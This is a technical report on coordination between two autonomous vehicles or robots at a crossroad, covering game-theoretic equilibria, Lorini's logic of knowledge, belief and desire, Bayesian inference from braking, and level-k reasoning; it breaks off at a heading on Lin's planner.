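# Coordination between two autonomous vehicles or mobile robots at a crossroad

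## The crossing problem and the terms it needs

Coordination at a crossing is the problem of deciding which of two vehicles or robots goes first when their paths cross. It arises at a crossroad without a traffic light or where two hospital corridors meet. Each vehicle or robot should get through without delay or collision, but it has to act before the other's next move is known. Human drivers usually settle this quickly by braking slightly or waving. Vehicles and robots without drivers need another method, which someone has to design.

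Driverless cars, which until recently mostly had to deal with people, now also meet each other. In Austin, Texas, driverless taxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla, with its Cybercab, share the streets. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, described a video of a standoff between one car from each company. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds the account of the person who filmed it. The street was narrow, with parked cars along both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward and the Cybercab backed up to make room, but several rounds of this freed none of them. Each car decided from its own sensors and software, and the three had no means of negotiating. In early November Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported another standoff, which began when a Waymo turned right into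 the wrong lane.

These clips and bystanders' accounts are evidence that standoffs happen, but they reveal little about how often. A narrow street is not a crossroad, but it presents the same difficulty, because only one car can use a piece of the road at a time and the cars have no agreed order for using it.

### The crossroad game

In *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, the logician Lorini (2021) reduced the problem to something close to its simplest form. Two agents, which may be mobile robots or autonomous vehicles, meet at a crossroad, and each can continue or stop. If one continues and the other stops, only the one that stops loses time. If both stop, or if both continue and collide, both lose time. At least one agent is therefore delayed in every case. The example comes from a paper Lorini presented in 2019 at JELIA, a European conference on logic in artificial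 intelligence. The 2021 article added the treatment of choice that turns the example into a game.

Lorini ranks what each agent finds plausible and desirable but attaches no numbers to the outcomes. Numbers make it easier to compare coordination methods, so this report assigns a penalty of 0 for passing while the other agent stops, 4 for any stop, and 1,000 to each agent for a collision. In each cell below, agent 1's result comes first.

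| | Agent 2 continues | Agent 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 continues** | −1000, −1000 (collision) | 0, −4 |
| **Agent 1 stops** | −4, 0 | −4, −4 |

The figures are invented for illustration. How heavily people weigh a crash against a delay depends a good deal on the setting. Camara and Fox (2022) review their own experiments on the question in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*. When pairs of volunteers walked towards each other in a laboratory, the model that best fitted their behaviour treated a collision as only about as bad as a three-second delay. When volunteers crossed in front of a car in virtual reality, avoiding a collision mattered so much that time hardly counted. Camara and Fox attribute the laboratory result to people feeling safe there and behaving as if in a competition. The exact ratio does not change the structure of the crossroad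 game, as long as passing is better than waiting and waiting is better than crashing.

### Two equilibria and no way to choose

An agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other agent does. If agent 2 continues, agent 1 loses 1,000 by continuing and 4 by stopping, so it should stop. If agent 2 stops, agent 1 loses nothing by continuing and 4 by stopping, so it should continue. The same holds with the agents swapped, so each agent's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. Lorini also derives this result from the rankings alone.

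A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither agent gains by changing its own action alone. "Both continue" is not an equilibrium, since either agent would lose 996 less by stopping. "Both stop" is not one either, since either agent would lose 4 less by continuing. The other two cells are equilibria. When agent 1 continues and agent 2 stops, agent 1 already has its best possible result, and agent 2 could only change its loss from 4 to 1,000. The same reasoning applies when agent 2 continues and agent 1 stops.

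So the game has two equilibria in pure actions, meaning without any random choice. Agent 1 prefers the one in which it passes, and agent 2 prefers the other. Adding up the losses does not decide between them, because the total is 4 in both. Neither agent has a better claim to pass, because the table is the same from each agent's side.

This symmetry is also a practical problem. Two vehicles that run the same deterministic program and see the same situation from their two sides will choose the same action. Both equilibria require different actions, so the vehicles can only crash or stop together, however well the program reasons about the table. They need something to tell them apart, which can be a difference in position, a rule, a message, a random draw or a shared signal.

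Lorini proves that if both agents are rational and each correctly believes what the other will do, their actions form an equilibrium. At a crossroad, the rationality condition is easy to meet, but correct belief is hard because each agent's choice depends on a choice the other has not yet revealed.

Game theorists call close relatives of this game chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Biologists call them hawk-dove, after animals that either fight over food or give way. In the textbook version of chicken, a driver who swerves does better if the other swerves too, whereas here a vehicle that stops loses 4 whether or not the other stops.

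### Why guarding against a crash invites a deadlock

The crossroad game can go wrong in two ways. A collision occurs when both agents continue, and a deadlock occurs when both stop and neither moves off. The table gives each agent a loss of 4 when both stop, but this covers only a single halt. Each vehicle loses another 4 every time they face the same choice and both stop again, so the table somewhat understates the loss from deadlock.

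Suppose a careful agent 1 estimates that agent 2 will continue with probability *q*. If agent 1 continues, its expected loss is 1,000 × *q*. If it stops, it loses 4 for certain. Continuing is therefore better only if *q* is below 0.004, which means agent 1 must be more than 99.6% sure that agent 2 will stop. It can rarely be that sure about a stranger at a crossroad, so it stops. Agent 2 reasons the same way and also stops.

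Programming a vehicle to move off after standing still for three seconds breaks the deadlock when the other vehicle stays put. If both vehicles run this program, they wait three seconds and then drive into each other. If each also brakes as soon as it detects the other moving, they avoid the crash but end up deadlocked again.

Camara and Fox describe the same problem between driverless cars and pedestrians. Designers currently make these cars yield to everyone, so pedestrians who know this can step out every time, and on a busy street the car makes no progress. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In the model Camara and Fox use, the car avoids it by occasionally refusing to yield, which gives pedestrians a reason to hold back but causes a collision in a very small share of encounters. They consider it unethical to risk a crash deliberately and look for milder threats. That seems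 right, but as long as the car and the pedestrian can influence each other only through movement, less freezing means more danger.

### Movement, signals and priority rules

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, proposed the term space-sharing conflict for any situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. They call the contested area the conflict space. The term is wider than "conflict", which traffic researchers long used only when two road users were already on course to collide. It also covers the ordinary case in which both slow down early enough that a collision course never develops.

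The definition refers to an observer because a vehicle can act only on what it can perceive. A definition that required knowing everybody's true intentions would be of no use to it. A driver who sees a pedestrian walking towards the kerb while looking at a phone has a conflict to deal with, but the pedestrian, who has not seen the car, has none. A conflict can therefore end when somebody changes speed or course, or when somebody learns something that removes it, for instance that the other car was going to turn off anyway.

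Markkula and colleagues also distinguished implicit from explicit communication, which earlier authors had separated in various and sometimes vague ways. Implicit communication is behaviour that affects a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal or a request. The standard example is early braking, which slows the car and signals to the other driver that the car is going to yield. Explicit communication carries a signal or a request without affecting the sender's own movement or perception. Examples include headlight flashes, the horn, hand gestures and radio messages between vehicles, which are part of what engineers call V2X.

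Implicit communication does not have to be intentional. A car that drifts towards the next lane informs the drivers behind it even if its own driver has not noticed them. Driverless cars have fewer ways to communicate implicitly than human drivers do. A human driver can show by a look that they have seen somebody, but most of a driverless car's sensors do not visibly turn towards what they are observing, so the car can communicate implicitly only through its movement.

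Human road users coordinate mostly through movement. Researchers in the University of Leeds' *interACT* project watched road users in Britain, Germany and Greece and found that they rarely used explicit signals at the sites studied. They used slightly more in a station car park, where everybody moves slowly. These findings may not be a good guide for manufacturers of autonomous vehicles. People may need so few signals because they share years of driving habits, and cars from different companies may not have such habits in common.

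A priority rule, such as "first come, first go", is known to both agents and determines who goes first. Unlike either kind of communication, it needs no message during the encounter. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) treats such rules as shared expectations that narrow down what an agent needs to consider possible. In the crossroad game, a rule that gives agent 1 priority selects one of the two equilibria. If each agent expects the other to obey the rule, obeying it is each agent's best response. But the rule has to apply clearly to the case. "First come, first go" helps little when two cars arrive together, or when each believes the other arrived first.

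### What a real approach adds

The crossroad game is clear because it is drastically simplified. It has two agents, whereas the Austin street had three. It also gives both agents the same losses, although a crash is far more dangerous for a pedestrian than for a car. If agent 1 lost 10,000 instead of 1,000 in a collision, both equilibria would stay the same, but agent 1 would have to be more than 99.96% sure that the other would yield before continuing. When Camara and Fox varied the crash losses in their model, they similarly found that the agent with more to lose yields more often. They suggest that this gives people in a hurry a selfish reason to buy a heavy car.

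The most drastic simplification is the single simultaneous choice. Real vehicles approach over some distance, at some speed, and can change their minds on the way. The model that Camara and Fox use, called Sequential Chicken, puts this back in a simple form. It divides the road into squares and time into turns. On every turn both agents choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two. Their choices lead to one of four new positions, and from there they play again. If *x* and *y* are the agents' distances from the collision point, the value of being at (*x*, *y*) is the value of a small two-by-two game whose four entries are the values of the positions that can follow:

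(*x*−1, *y*−1), (*x*−1, *y*−2), (*x*−2, *y*−1), (*x*−2, *y*−2).

Since both agents always move forward, the chain must end in a crash or with an agent safely across, and one can work back from those endings to find the best choice at every distance. In the model, when the two agents are equally far from the crossing, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. The agents cannot steer aside or send signals, so they can communicate only through their speed.

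Differences in distance or speed help because they can break the symmetry. Schumann and colleagues simulated two cars heading for an intersection at 10 metres per second, one of them from 65 metres away. Each simulated driver had only the other car's movement to go by. These drivers imitate human ones, so the results do not describe any company's software. A lead of 5 metres, or half a second, was enough for the leading car to go first every time. When both started level, nearly half the runs ended in deadlock. In one run with a level start, both cars braked, but one braked a little harder and the other crossed. In another, they braked almost identically until both stopped, and they stayed stopped because each driver expected that the other might start at any moment.

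## Describing what each agent knows and wants

An engineer who builds a hospital robot rarely has trustworthy figures for how much worse a collision is than a delay, or for the probability that an approaching robot will stop. The engineer can more easily rank outcomes, judging that a collision is worse than waiting, that waiting is worse than passing at once, and that a robot that has begun to brake is more likely to stop than continue. Lorini uses only such rankings to define knowledge, belief and desire precisely enough to prove what a rational agent will do at the crossroad.

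"Belief" and "desire" are technical terms here. A robot desires to pass if its program ranks the possible situations in a certain way, whether or not the robot feels anything.

Definitions like these let engineers state what a system must guarantee and have a computer check whether it does. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a railway crossing, where a train, a gate and a controller exchange signals and must together ensure that the train is never at the crossing while the gate is up.

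### Situations an agent cannot tell apart

One can describe what an agent knows by listing the situations that fit its information. The agent knows whatever is true in all of them. This method goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with a job interview. Alice and Bob have agreed to meet in a coffeehouse at noon, and the traffic is unpredictable. At ten to twelve each of them knows whether they themselves will be on time, but not whether the other will. Suppose both will be. Alice cannot rule out the situation in which Bob is late, so she does not know whether he will be punctual. Bob does not know whether Alice will be punctual either, but he does know that she knows, because she has the answer in both of the situations he considers possible. The same list of situations therefore covers facts about the world and facts about what the other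 person knows.

Each of two robots at a crossroad has access to its own program and sensors but not to the other's. Lorini writes *w* ≡₁ *v* when agent 1, in situation *w*, cannot rule out that it is in situation *v*. An agent cannot distinguish a situation from itself, so it always considers the actual situation possible.

### Two rankings and four attitudes

A list of possible situations does not distinguish likely ones from remote ones, so Lorini gives each agent two rankings of the situations it cannot tell apart. The plausibility ordering ranks them by how likely the agent thinks they are, and *w* ⪯₁,P *v* means that agent 1 finds *v* at least as plausible as *w*. The desirability ordering ranks them by how much the agent wants them, and *w* ⪯₁,D *v* means that agent 1 finds *v* at least as desirable as *w*. With ≺ in place of ⪯, *w* is strictly less plausible or desirable than *v*.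 Ties are allowed, but the agent must be able to compare any two situations on its list.

The four attitudes below require only these relations. In the table, φ stands for any statement and ‖φ‖ for the situations on agent 1's list in which φ is true. Best₁(*w*) contains the situations on the list that agent 1 finds most plausible, and Worst₁(*w*) contains those it finds least desirable.

| In situation *w*, agent 1 … | Symbols | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
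|---|---|---|---|
| knows φ | [≡₁]φ | φ is true in every situation on its list | *v* is in ‖φ‖ whenever *w* ≡₁ *v* |
| believes φ | B₁φ | φ is true in all its most plausible situations | Best₁(*w*) ⊆ ‖φ‖ |
| desires φ | D₁φ | φ is false in all its least desirable situations | Worst₁(*w*) ∩ ‖φ‖ = ∅ |
| strongly desires φ | SD₁φ | every situation with φ is more desirable than every situation without it | *u* ≺₁,D *v* for all *v* in ‖φ‖ and *u* in ‖¬φ‖ |

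An agent's knowledge is always true because the actual situation is on its list of possible situations, but it can believe something false if it ranks the actual situation as less plausible than others.

The formal notion of desire is much weaker than the everyday one. An agent desires φ if φ is never part of the worst that can happen. An agent that desires φ therefore also desires "φ and ψ", whatever ψ is. For example, an agent that desires not to collide also "desires" to avoid a collision by standing deadlocked at the crossroad opposite another stationary robot. Lorini recognises the general problem and introduces strong desire as one way to block such inferences.

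The two rankings are independent, so wanting something never makes it more plausible to the agent. Lorini calls an agent a wishful thinker if it believes whatever it strongly desires unless it has reason to believe the contrary, and shows how an extra condition on the rankings would produce such an agent. Two wishful thinkers at a crossroad would each believe it was the one about to pass.

### The crossroad in four situations

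Lorini describes the crossroad with three statements that can each be true or false: the agents collide (*co*), agent 1 loses time (*lo*₁), and agent 2 loses time (*lo*₂). This allows eight combinations. Lorini then adds hypotheses about the agents one at a time.

Under **Hypothesis 1**, both agents know that at least one of them must lose time, and that they do not collide if exactly one does. This rules out four of the eight combinations: the two in which neither agent loses time, and the two in which the agents collide but only one loses time.

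**Hypothesis 2** is that both agents consider each of the four remaining situations possible: a collision, a deadlock, and the two orders of passing.

**Hypothesis 3** concerns desire. Each agent strongly desires not to lose time and strongly desires not to collide.

Hypothesis 3 largely determines the desirability orderings. Agent 1, for example, avoids losing time in only one of the four situations, when it passes alone. It strongly desires not to lose time, so it ranks that situation highest. It also strongly desires not to collide, so it ranks the collision lowest. The other two situations lie in between.

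| Situation | *co* | *lo*₁ | *lo*₂ | Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 passes alone | false | false | true | best | middle |
| Agent 2 passes alone | false | true | false | middle | best |
| Both stop | false | true | true | middle | middle |
| Collision | true | true | true | worst | worst |

The hypotheses do not specify how agent 1 ranks the two middle situations, the other agent passing and both standing still. In the crossroad game, each has a loss of 4. A considerate agent would prefer that the other pass, while a spiteful agent would prefer the standstill. Both preferences fit Hypothesis 3, and none of the results below depends on this ranking.

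The table makes several of Lorini's conclusions easy to check. Both agents know that they would both lose time in a collision, since they both do in the only row with one. Each agent desires both of the situations in which exactly one of them is delayed, because the collision is its only worst situation. Agent 1 therefore desires, in the weak sense, even the situation in which it gives way.

### What each agent strongly desires

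One of the conclusions in the preprint of Lorini's article does not survive the same check. According to formula (10), Hypotheses 2 and 3 imply that neither agent strongly desires either of the situations in which only one of them loses time:

¬SD*ᵢ*(*lo*₁ ∧ ¬*lo*₂) ∧ ¬SD*ᵢ*(¬*lo*₁ ∧ *lo*₂), for *i* = 1 and *i* = 2.

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". For agent 1, the second half of the formula means that it does not strongly desire to pass alone. But only one row of the table satisfies "agent 1 keeps its time and agent 2 loses time", and agent 1 ranks that row strictly above each of the others, so by definition it does strongly desire to pass alone. The four-situation model satisfies Hypotheses 2 and 3 and makes formula (10) false, so the formula is not valid.

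The formula could be true if the agents also considered a fifth situation possible, in which neither lost any time. Agent 1 might like that situation as much as passing alone, so it would no longer prefer passing alone to everything else. Hypothesis 1 excludes this situation, but Lorini does not list that hypothesis among the premises of formula (10). Adding it would strengthen the objection to the formula. If at least one agent must lose time, "agent 1 keeps its time" and "agent 1 keeps its time and agent 2 loses time" are true in exactly the same situations. Agent 1 strongly desires the first by assumption, so it must also strongly desire the second.

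Half of formula (10) is correct. Neither agent strongly desires to let the other pass, since each prefers to pass itself. The corrected statement describes the crossroad better, because each agent strongly desires to pass alone and they cannot both get what they want. If formula (10) were true, this conflict would not appear in their strong desires for these outcomes. The error does not affect the results about choice, because their proofs do not use the formula.

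### From wanting to choosing

Lorini's extension to games adds actions to the agents' attitudes. Each agent makes a choice in each situation, here to continue or to stop. The extension also requires that no agent's choice can rule out a choice available to another. If agent 1 considers it possible that it will continue, and possible that agent 2 will continue, then it must consider it possible that both will.

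Under **Hypothesis 4**, the agents know the result of each pair of actions, as in the crossroad game. Each row of the table now corresponds to one pair of actions. (When one agent continues and the other stops, the agent that stops loses time. The preprint's formula is correct on this point, but its verbal explanation mistakenly assigns the loss to the agent that continues.)

**Hypothesis 5** requires that whether agent 1 finds it plausible that agent 2 will continue does not depend on what agent 1 does. In the model, if "both continue" is among agent 1's most plausible situations, then "agent 1 stops and agent 2 continues" must be too, and vice versa. The same applies to the two situations in which agent 2 stops, and to agent 2's beliefs about agent 1. Lorini justifies this on the grounds that these are the beliefs an agent holds just before it chooses.

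To compare actions by rankings alone, one needs a rule for comparing sets of situations, since an action can turn out in more than one way. Lorini provides two. An optimistic agent compares the best situations on each side, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst. In Lorini's "realistic" versions of these rules, which the game extension uses, the agent considers only the situations it finds most plausible:

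- For an optimist, φ is at least as good as ψ if for every most plausible situation with ψ there is a most plausible situation with φ that is at least as desirable.
- For a pessimist, φ is at least as good as ψ if for every most plausible situation with φ there is a most plausible situation with ψ that is at most as desirable.

An agent's action is then a best response to the other agent's action if it is at least as good as every alternative by the agent's own rule, with the other's action held fixed.

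The proof that stopping is agent 1's best response when agent 2 continues involves only two situations, the collision and the one in which agent 2 passes alone. By Hypothesis 5, either both are among agent 1's most plausible situations or neither is. If both are, agent 1 prefers stopping because its strong desire not to collide ranks the collision lower. This holds whether agent 1 is an optimist or a pessimist, because each of its actions leads to only one situation, which is both the best and the worst case. If neither is among the most plausible, the best-response condition holds trivially because there is nothing to compare.

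Similar reasoning shows that, conversely, continuing is the best response to stopping. If agent 2 stops, agent 1 can either pass alone or stop too. Agent 1 loses time only if it stops, so its strong desire not to lose time makes continuing the better choice. By symmetry, both results also hold for agent 2.

Without Hypothesis 5, the argument fails. Suppose agent 1 found a collision plausible but did not find it plausible that it would stop while agent 2 continued. An optimistic agent 1 would then have no plausible situation in which stopping avoided a collision, so stopping would not count as its best response. Such an agent has in effect already decided what it will do.

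### Two optimists collide, two pessimists wait

Best responses assume that the other agent's action is fixed. A robot that meets a stranger has to choose without assuming this, so it begins to matter whether the robot is an optimist or a pessimist. Lorini defines rationality separately for each. Either is rational if it never chooses an action that it would be better not to choose, but an optimist judges this by the best plausible outcomes and a pessimist by the worst.

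If both agents find all four pairs of actions equally plausible, then all four situations are among the most plausible, and both definitions apply to the whole table. This assumption is a natural way to describe complete uncertainty about the other agent, and it satisfies Hypothesis 5. Lorini does not work out this case, but the result follows directly from the definitions.

Take an optimistic agent 1:

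1. If it continues, it either passes alone or collides. The better of these is passing alone, its best situation overall.
2. If it stops, either agent 2 passes or both stop. Both are middle situations.
3. The best outcome of continuing is strictly better than the best outcome of stopping, so stopping is not rational for it. It continues.

A pessimistic agent 1 has the same rankings and the same beliefs:

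1. If it continues, the worse of the two outcomes is the collision, its worst situation overall.
2. If it stops, even the worse outcome is a middle situation.
3. The worst outcome of stopping is strictly better than the worst outcome of continuing, so continuing is not rational for it. It stops.

The same reasoning holds for agent 2. With the losses of the crossroad game filled in, the possible encounters are these:

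| | Agent 2 is an optimist | Agent 2 is a pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is an optimist** | Both continue and collide: −1000, −1000 | Agent 1 passes: 0, −4 |
| **Agent 1 is a pessimist** | Agent 2 passes: −4, 0 | Both stop: −4, −4 |

Only a mixed pair gets through the crossroad, although every agent in the table is rational by its own standard. Two optimists collide even though neither makes a mistake in its reasoning. Each finds it equally plausible that the other will stop or keep going, and chooses based on the best case.

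This table has the same numbers as the crossroad game, with "optimist" in place of "continue" and "pessimist" in place of "stop". A manufacturer choosing a temperament for its vehicles therefore faces the original problem again, and giving every vehicle the same temperament fails just as giving every vehicle the same program does. The manufacturer could make vehicles optimistic when they come from the right and pessimistic when they come from the left, and they would get through every time. But that is a priority rule, which the manufacturer could program more directly without using optimism and pessimism.

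Whether an agent is an optimist or a pessimist matters only because the agents are so uncertain about what the other will do. If agent 1 finds it more plausible that agent 2 will continue, it disregards the situations in which agent 2 stops. It then compares only colliding with waiting, so both optimists and pessimists stop. If agent 1 finds it more plausible that agent 2 will stop, both types continue. An engineer may therefore gain more from improving a robot's prediction of the other agent than from adjusting its caution, provided that the prediction is right.

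### Correct beliefs lead to equilibrium

Lorini states in Proposition 15 of the article that rational agents with correct beliefs about each other's choices reach an equilibrium. The proposition covers groups of optimists and groups of pessimists. Lorini calls the equilibrium subjective because each agent's action is a best response according to its own rankings.

The proof uses the fact that a rational agent's action is at least as good as its alternatives across the situations it finds most plausible. If the agent believes that the other will stop, then the other stops in all of those situations, so holding the other's action fixed does not change the comparison. The agent's action is therefore a best response to stopping, and because the belief is correct, it is a best response to what the other agent actually does.

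At the crossroad this leaves only the two outcomes in which one agent passes and the other waits.

Brandenburger and Aumann (1995) had proved a similar result for numerical payoffs in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. If each of two players knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and the other's conjecture (what the other expects it to do), then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Players need less of the endless chain of "I know that you know that I know" than theorists had supposed, and perhaps none of it. Lorini's version needs no probabilities and allows agents that do not know each other's preferences, but it requires each agent to be right about the other's actual choice.

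In this logic, an equilibrium does not guarantee safety unless the agents' beliefs about each other are correct. Suppose each agent wrongly believes that the other will stop. Both continue, and they collide. The collision still counts as a subjective equilibrium by Lorini's definition. To test whether continuing is agent 1's best response to agent 2's continuing, we look at those of agent 1's most plausible situations in which agent 2 continues. There are none, because agent 1 believes that agent 2 will stop, so the test cannot fail. The same is true for agent 2. An engineer who wants to prove that two robots will not collide therefore has to prove that their beliefs about each other are correct.

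Proposition 15 assumes that the agents' beliefs are correct and doesn't explain how they become so. The proof works whether the beliefs come from a traffic rule, a radio message, long experience or luck. Rationality doesn't produce correct beliefs either. Under complete uncertainty, as described above, two rational agents of the same type never reach one of the two good outcomes. If an optimist learns that the other agent is also an optimist and expects it to continue, the first agent should stop. But if the other agent has learned the same thing and drawn the same conclusion, both stop.

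The pessimists' half of the proposition also has a flaw that matters when adding a third action, such as slowing down. In the preprint, a pessimist is rational if the worst outcome of its action is at least as good as the worst outcome of *not* choosing that action. This works with two actions, because not continuing means stopping, but with three the definition groups the other two actions together and counts only their worst outcome.

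Suppose agent 1 correctly believes that agent 2 will stop, and that continuing is better for agent 1 than slowing down, which is better than stopping. Slowing down then counts as rational because stopping is worse, even though continuing is better. Stopping may also count as rational for agent 2, if driving on into the slow agent 1 would be worse. Both agents are then rational and have correct beliefs, but their actions are not an equilibrium because agent 1's action is not a best response. Comparing the chosen action with each alternative separately fixes this. The half of the definition for optimistic agents needs no change, because an action whose best outcome beats the best outcome of all the alternatives together also beats each alternative's best outcome.

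### What rankings can and cannot express

Results proved from rankings hold for any numbers consistent with those rankings, so they don't depend on an estimate of how many seconds of delay would be as bad as a collision. The assumptions are also explicit, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can check whether each of the five hypotheses holds at a given crossing. Hypothesis 1 may well be false wherever two vehicles can get past each other with a slight change of speed.

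A drawback of ranking situations by plausibility is that it discards degrees of risk. Suppose agent 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that agent 2 will stop. If the engineer translates this into "stopping is more plausible than continuing", the collision is no longer among agent 1's most plausible situations, so even a pessimist who plans for the worst of those situations drives on. With the losses of the crossroad game, continuing has an expected loss of 400 and stopping a loss of 4, so a safety engineer would not consider this pessimist cautious.

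There are two ways around this, and both have drawbacks. The engineer can count a collision among the most plausible situations until the robot is more than 99.6% sure that the other will stop. This produces the right behaviour, but the threshold comes from the probabilities and losses that the rankings were supposed to replace. Alternatively, the robot can use Lorini's other version of preference, which covers every situation the agent considers possible, however implausible. A pessimistic robot then stops whenever it cannot rule out a collision, so two such robots will always wait for each other. The rankings show what kind of problem the crossroad is, but deciding when it is safe to go still requires numbers.

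Time is also missing, since Lorini's agents choose only once. This limit comes from the one-shot game, not from logics of knowledge in general. Lorini does define operations that reorder an agent's situations when it learns something, for instance from a message. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* uses a logic of knowledge to design rules for autonomous vehicles at an intersection. It proves that its protocols are safe and "live" (traffic does not get stuck forever), and extends the analysis to vehicles whose communication fails.

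The last limit is computational. Lorini proves that the logic is sound and complete, meaning that its axioms can be used to derive exactly the formulas that are true in every model. Checking a formula in one small model, as with formula (10) above, is routine. Deciding whether a formula is true in all models is much harder, and the article leaves open whether this problem is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always solve it in a finite time. Even if it is, the procedure may be slow. Lorini points out that the work can already grow exponentially with the length of the formula for a single agent with only the basic relations.

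Listing situations does not scale well either. Three facts gave eight combinations, but twenty facts give more than a million, and a real vehicle tracks far more. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, de Lima, Lorini and colleagues later proposed a more compact description for a related logic of beliefs and motives. It starts from a belief base, the statements an agent explicitly believes, so nobody has to write out every possible situation by hand.

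## Predicting what the other agent will do

Lorini's result requires each agent to predict the other's choice correctly, but that choice depends on the other's own prediction. Agent 1 should stop if agent 2 will continue. Agent 2 will continue if it expects agent 1 to stop, and it will expect that if it thinks agent 1 expects it to continue. This reasoning has no natural end, and at the crossroad each further step switches the best choice between stopping and continuing.

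Both equilibria remain consistent however far a vehicle follows the chain of reasoning, so a faster computer would not help. The designer therefore has to add information or an assumption from outside the chain. A vehicle can infer what the other has decided from how it moves, assume that the other reasons one step less deeply than itself, or rely on a model of how drivers actually behave.

### Inferring a decision from movement

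Suppose agent 1 has no idea whether agent 2 will yield, and so gives it a probability of 0.5. Agent 2 then brakes. Suppose also that vehicles that are going to yield are four times as likely to brake at this point as vehicles that are going to continue. Bayes' rule says how far agent 1 should change its mind:

odds of yielding after the observation = odds before × (probability of braking if yielding ÷ probability of braking if continuing)

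The odds against agent 2 continuing were 1 to 1 and are now 4 to 1, which leaves a one in five chance that it will continue. Given the losses in the crossroad game, agent 1 should go only if that chance is below 0.004, so it needs odds better than 249 to 1. Each further independent observation of braking multiplies the odds by four.

| Observations of braking | Odds that agent 2 yields | Chance that agent 2 continues | Agent 1's expected loss if it continues |
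|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 in 5 | 200 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 1 in 17 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 1 in 65 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 1 in 257 | 3.9 |

Stopping carries a penalty of 4, so continuing becomes the slightly better choice only after the fourth observation. The number of observations needed depends more on how strongly braking indicates yielding than on agent 1's initial belief. If yielding vehicles were only twice as likely to brake as non-yielding ones, agent 1 would need eight observations. If it instead started with an 80% belief that agent 2 will yield, it would still need three.

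Independent evidence is hard to get, because a sensor that measures the other car's speed twenty times a second records a single press of the brake pedal many times. If agent 1 counted every reading as new evidence, it would pass the threshold in about a fifth of a second. If agent 2 was only slowing for a pothole, all of those readings would mislead agent 1 in the same way.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, ran into a related problem. They simulated two drivers whose roads merge into one. Each driver holds a belief about where the other car will be at several moments over the next four seconds, in the form of a bell curve for each moment, and updates it from the other car's speed. If σ₀ is the width of the curve before an observation, *t* the number of seconds ahead, and σ the variation in speed that the driver allows for,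 the new width σ₁ follows from

σ₁² = σ²σ₀² ÷ (σ² + σ₀²/*t*²).

The observed speed does not appear in this formula, so every observation makes the driver more certain, even one that contradicts the previous one. With the published settings and no drag, a single observation narrows the curve for four seconds ahead from about 6.7 metres to 2.5, whether the other car has held its speed or has just braked hard. An observer should become less sure of where a car will be if it keeps alternating between braking and accelerating. Siebinga and his co-authors point out this flaw, and in a later version of the model inconsistent movement widens the curve.

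### Braking because the other brakes

Agent 2 may be braking because agent 1 is braking, and better bookkeeping does not fix this more basic problem. The factor of four was based on the assumption that a braking vehicle has decided to yield, but a careful vehicle that is still undecided also brakes to gain time.

Suppose both vehicles do this. Agent 1 sees agent 2 brake four times, puts the odds that it will yield at 256 to 1, and drives on. Agent 2 has seen agent 1 do the same and drives on at the same moment. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly but used the wrong likelihood ratio. The correct ratio compares how often yielding and continuing vehicles brake *when agent 1 is also braking*. If almost every vehicle brakes in that situation, the ratio is close to 1 and the braking is almost no evidence that agent 2 will yield. To calculate the ratio, agent 1 has to know how agent 2 responds to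 agent 1, which brings back the regress.

Agent 1 could try releasing its brake for a moment. If agent 2 stays back, that is much better evidence that it will yield than braking alone. But if agent 2 tries the same thing at the same time, they can deadlock.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, describe a misreading between two simulated drivers. The driver on the left accelerated, then changed its plan and braked, but the driver on the right had already braked in response to the acceleration. With both cars slowing down, the left one had to stop completely. This happened in two of the ten runs for one pair of drivers in one starting position. Human drivers in the same experiment misread each other in similar ways. They never stopped completely, but some of these encounters ended in a collision.

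### Reasoning one step further than the other

Level-k reasoning limits the chain of predictions about predictions by assuming that each agent reasons only a fixed number of steps. A level-0 agent does not consider the other agent's reasoning. A level-1 agent assumes that it faces a level-0 agent and chooses the best response, a level-2 agent assumes that it faces a level-1 agent, and so on. The idea comes from behavioural economics, where it describes people who think only a few steps ahead.

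If level 0 continues at the crossroad, level 1 stops, level 2 continues and level 3 stops. Even levels go and odd levels wait, so an encounter turns out well only when one agent's level is even and the other's is odd:

| | Agent 2 at level 0 | Agent 2 at level 1 | Agent 2 at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 at level 0** | Collision | Agent 1 passes | Collision |
| **Agent 1 at level 1** | Agent 2 passes | Deadlock | Agent 2 passes |
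| **Agent 1 at level 2** | Collision | Agent 1 passes | Collision |

Two agents that reason at the same level always fail to coordinate. Reasoning further ahead does not guarantee safety either. A level-2 agent assumes the other is a level-1 agent that will stop, so it goes, and it collides if the other is a level-0 agent, which does not reason about it at all.

The choice at every higher level also depends on level 0, and reverses if level 0 stops instead of continuing. Two manufacturers that define level 0 differently could both advertise "level-1" cars that do opposite things at the same crossing.

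### Lin's planner

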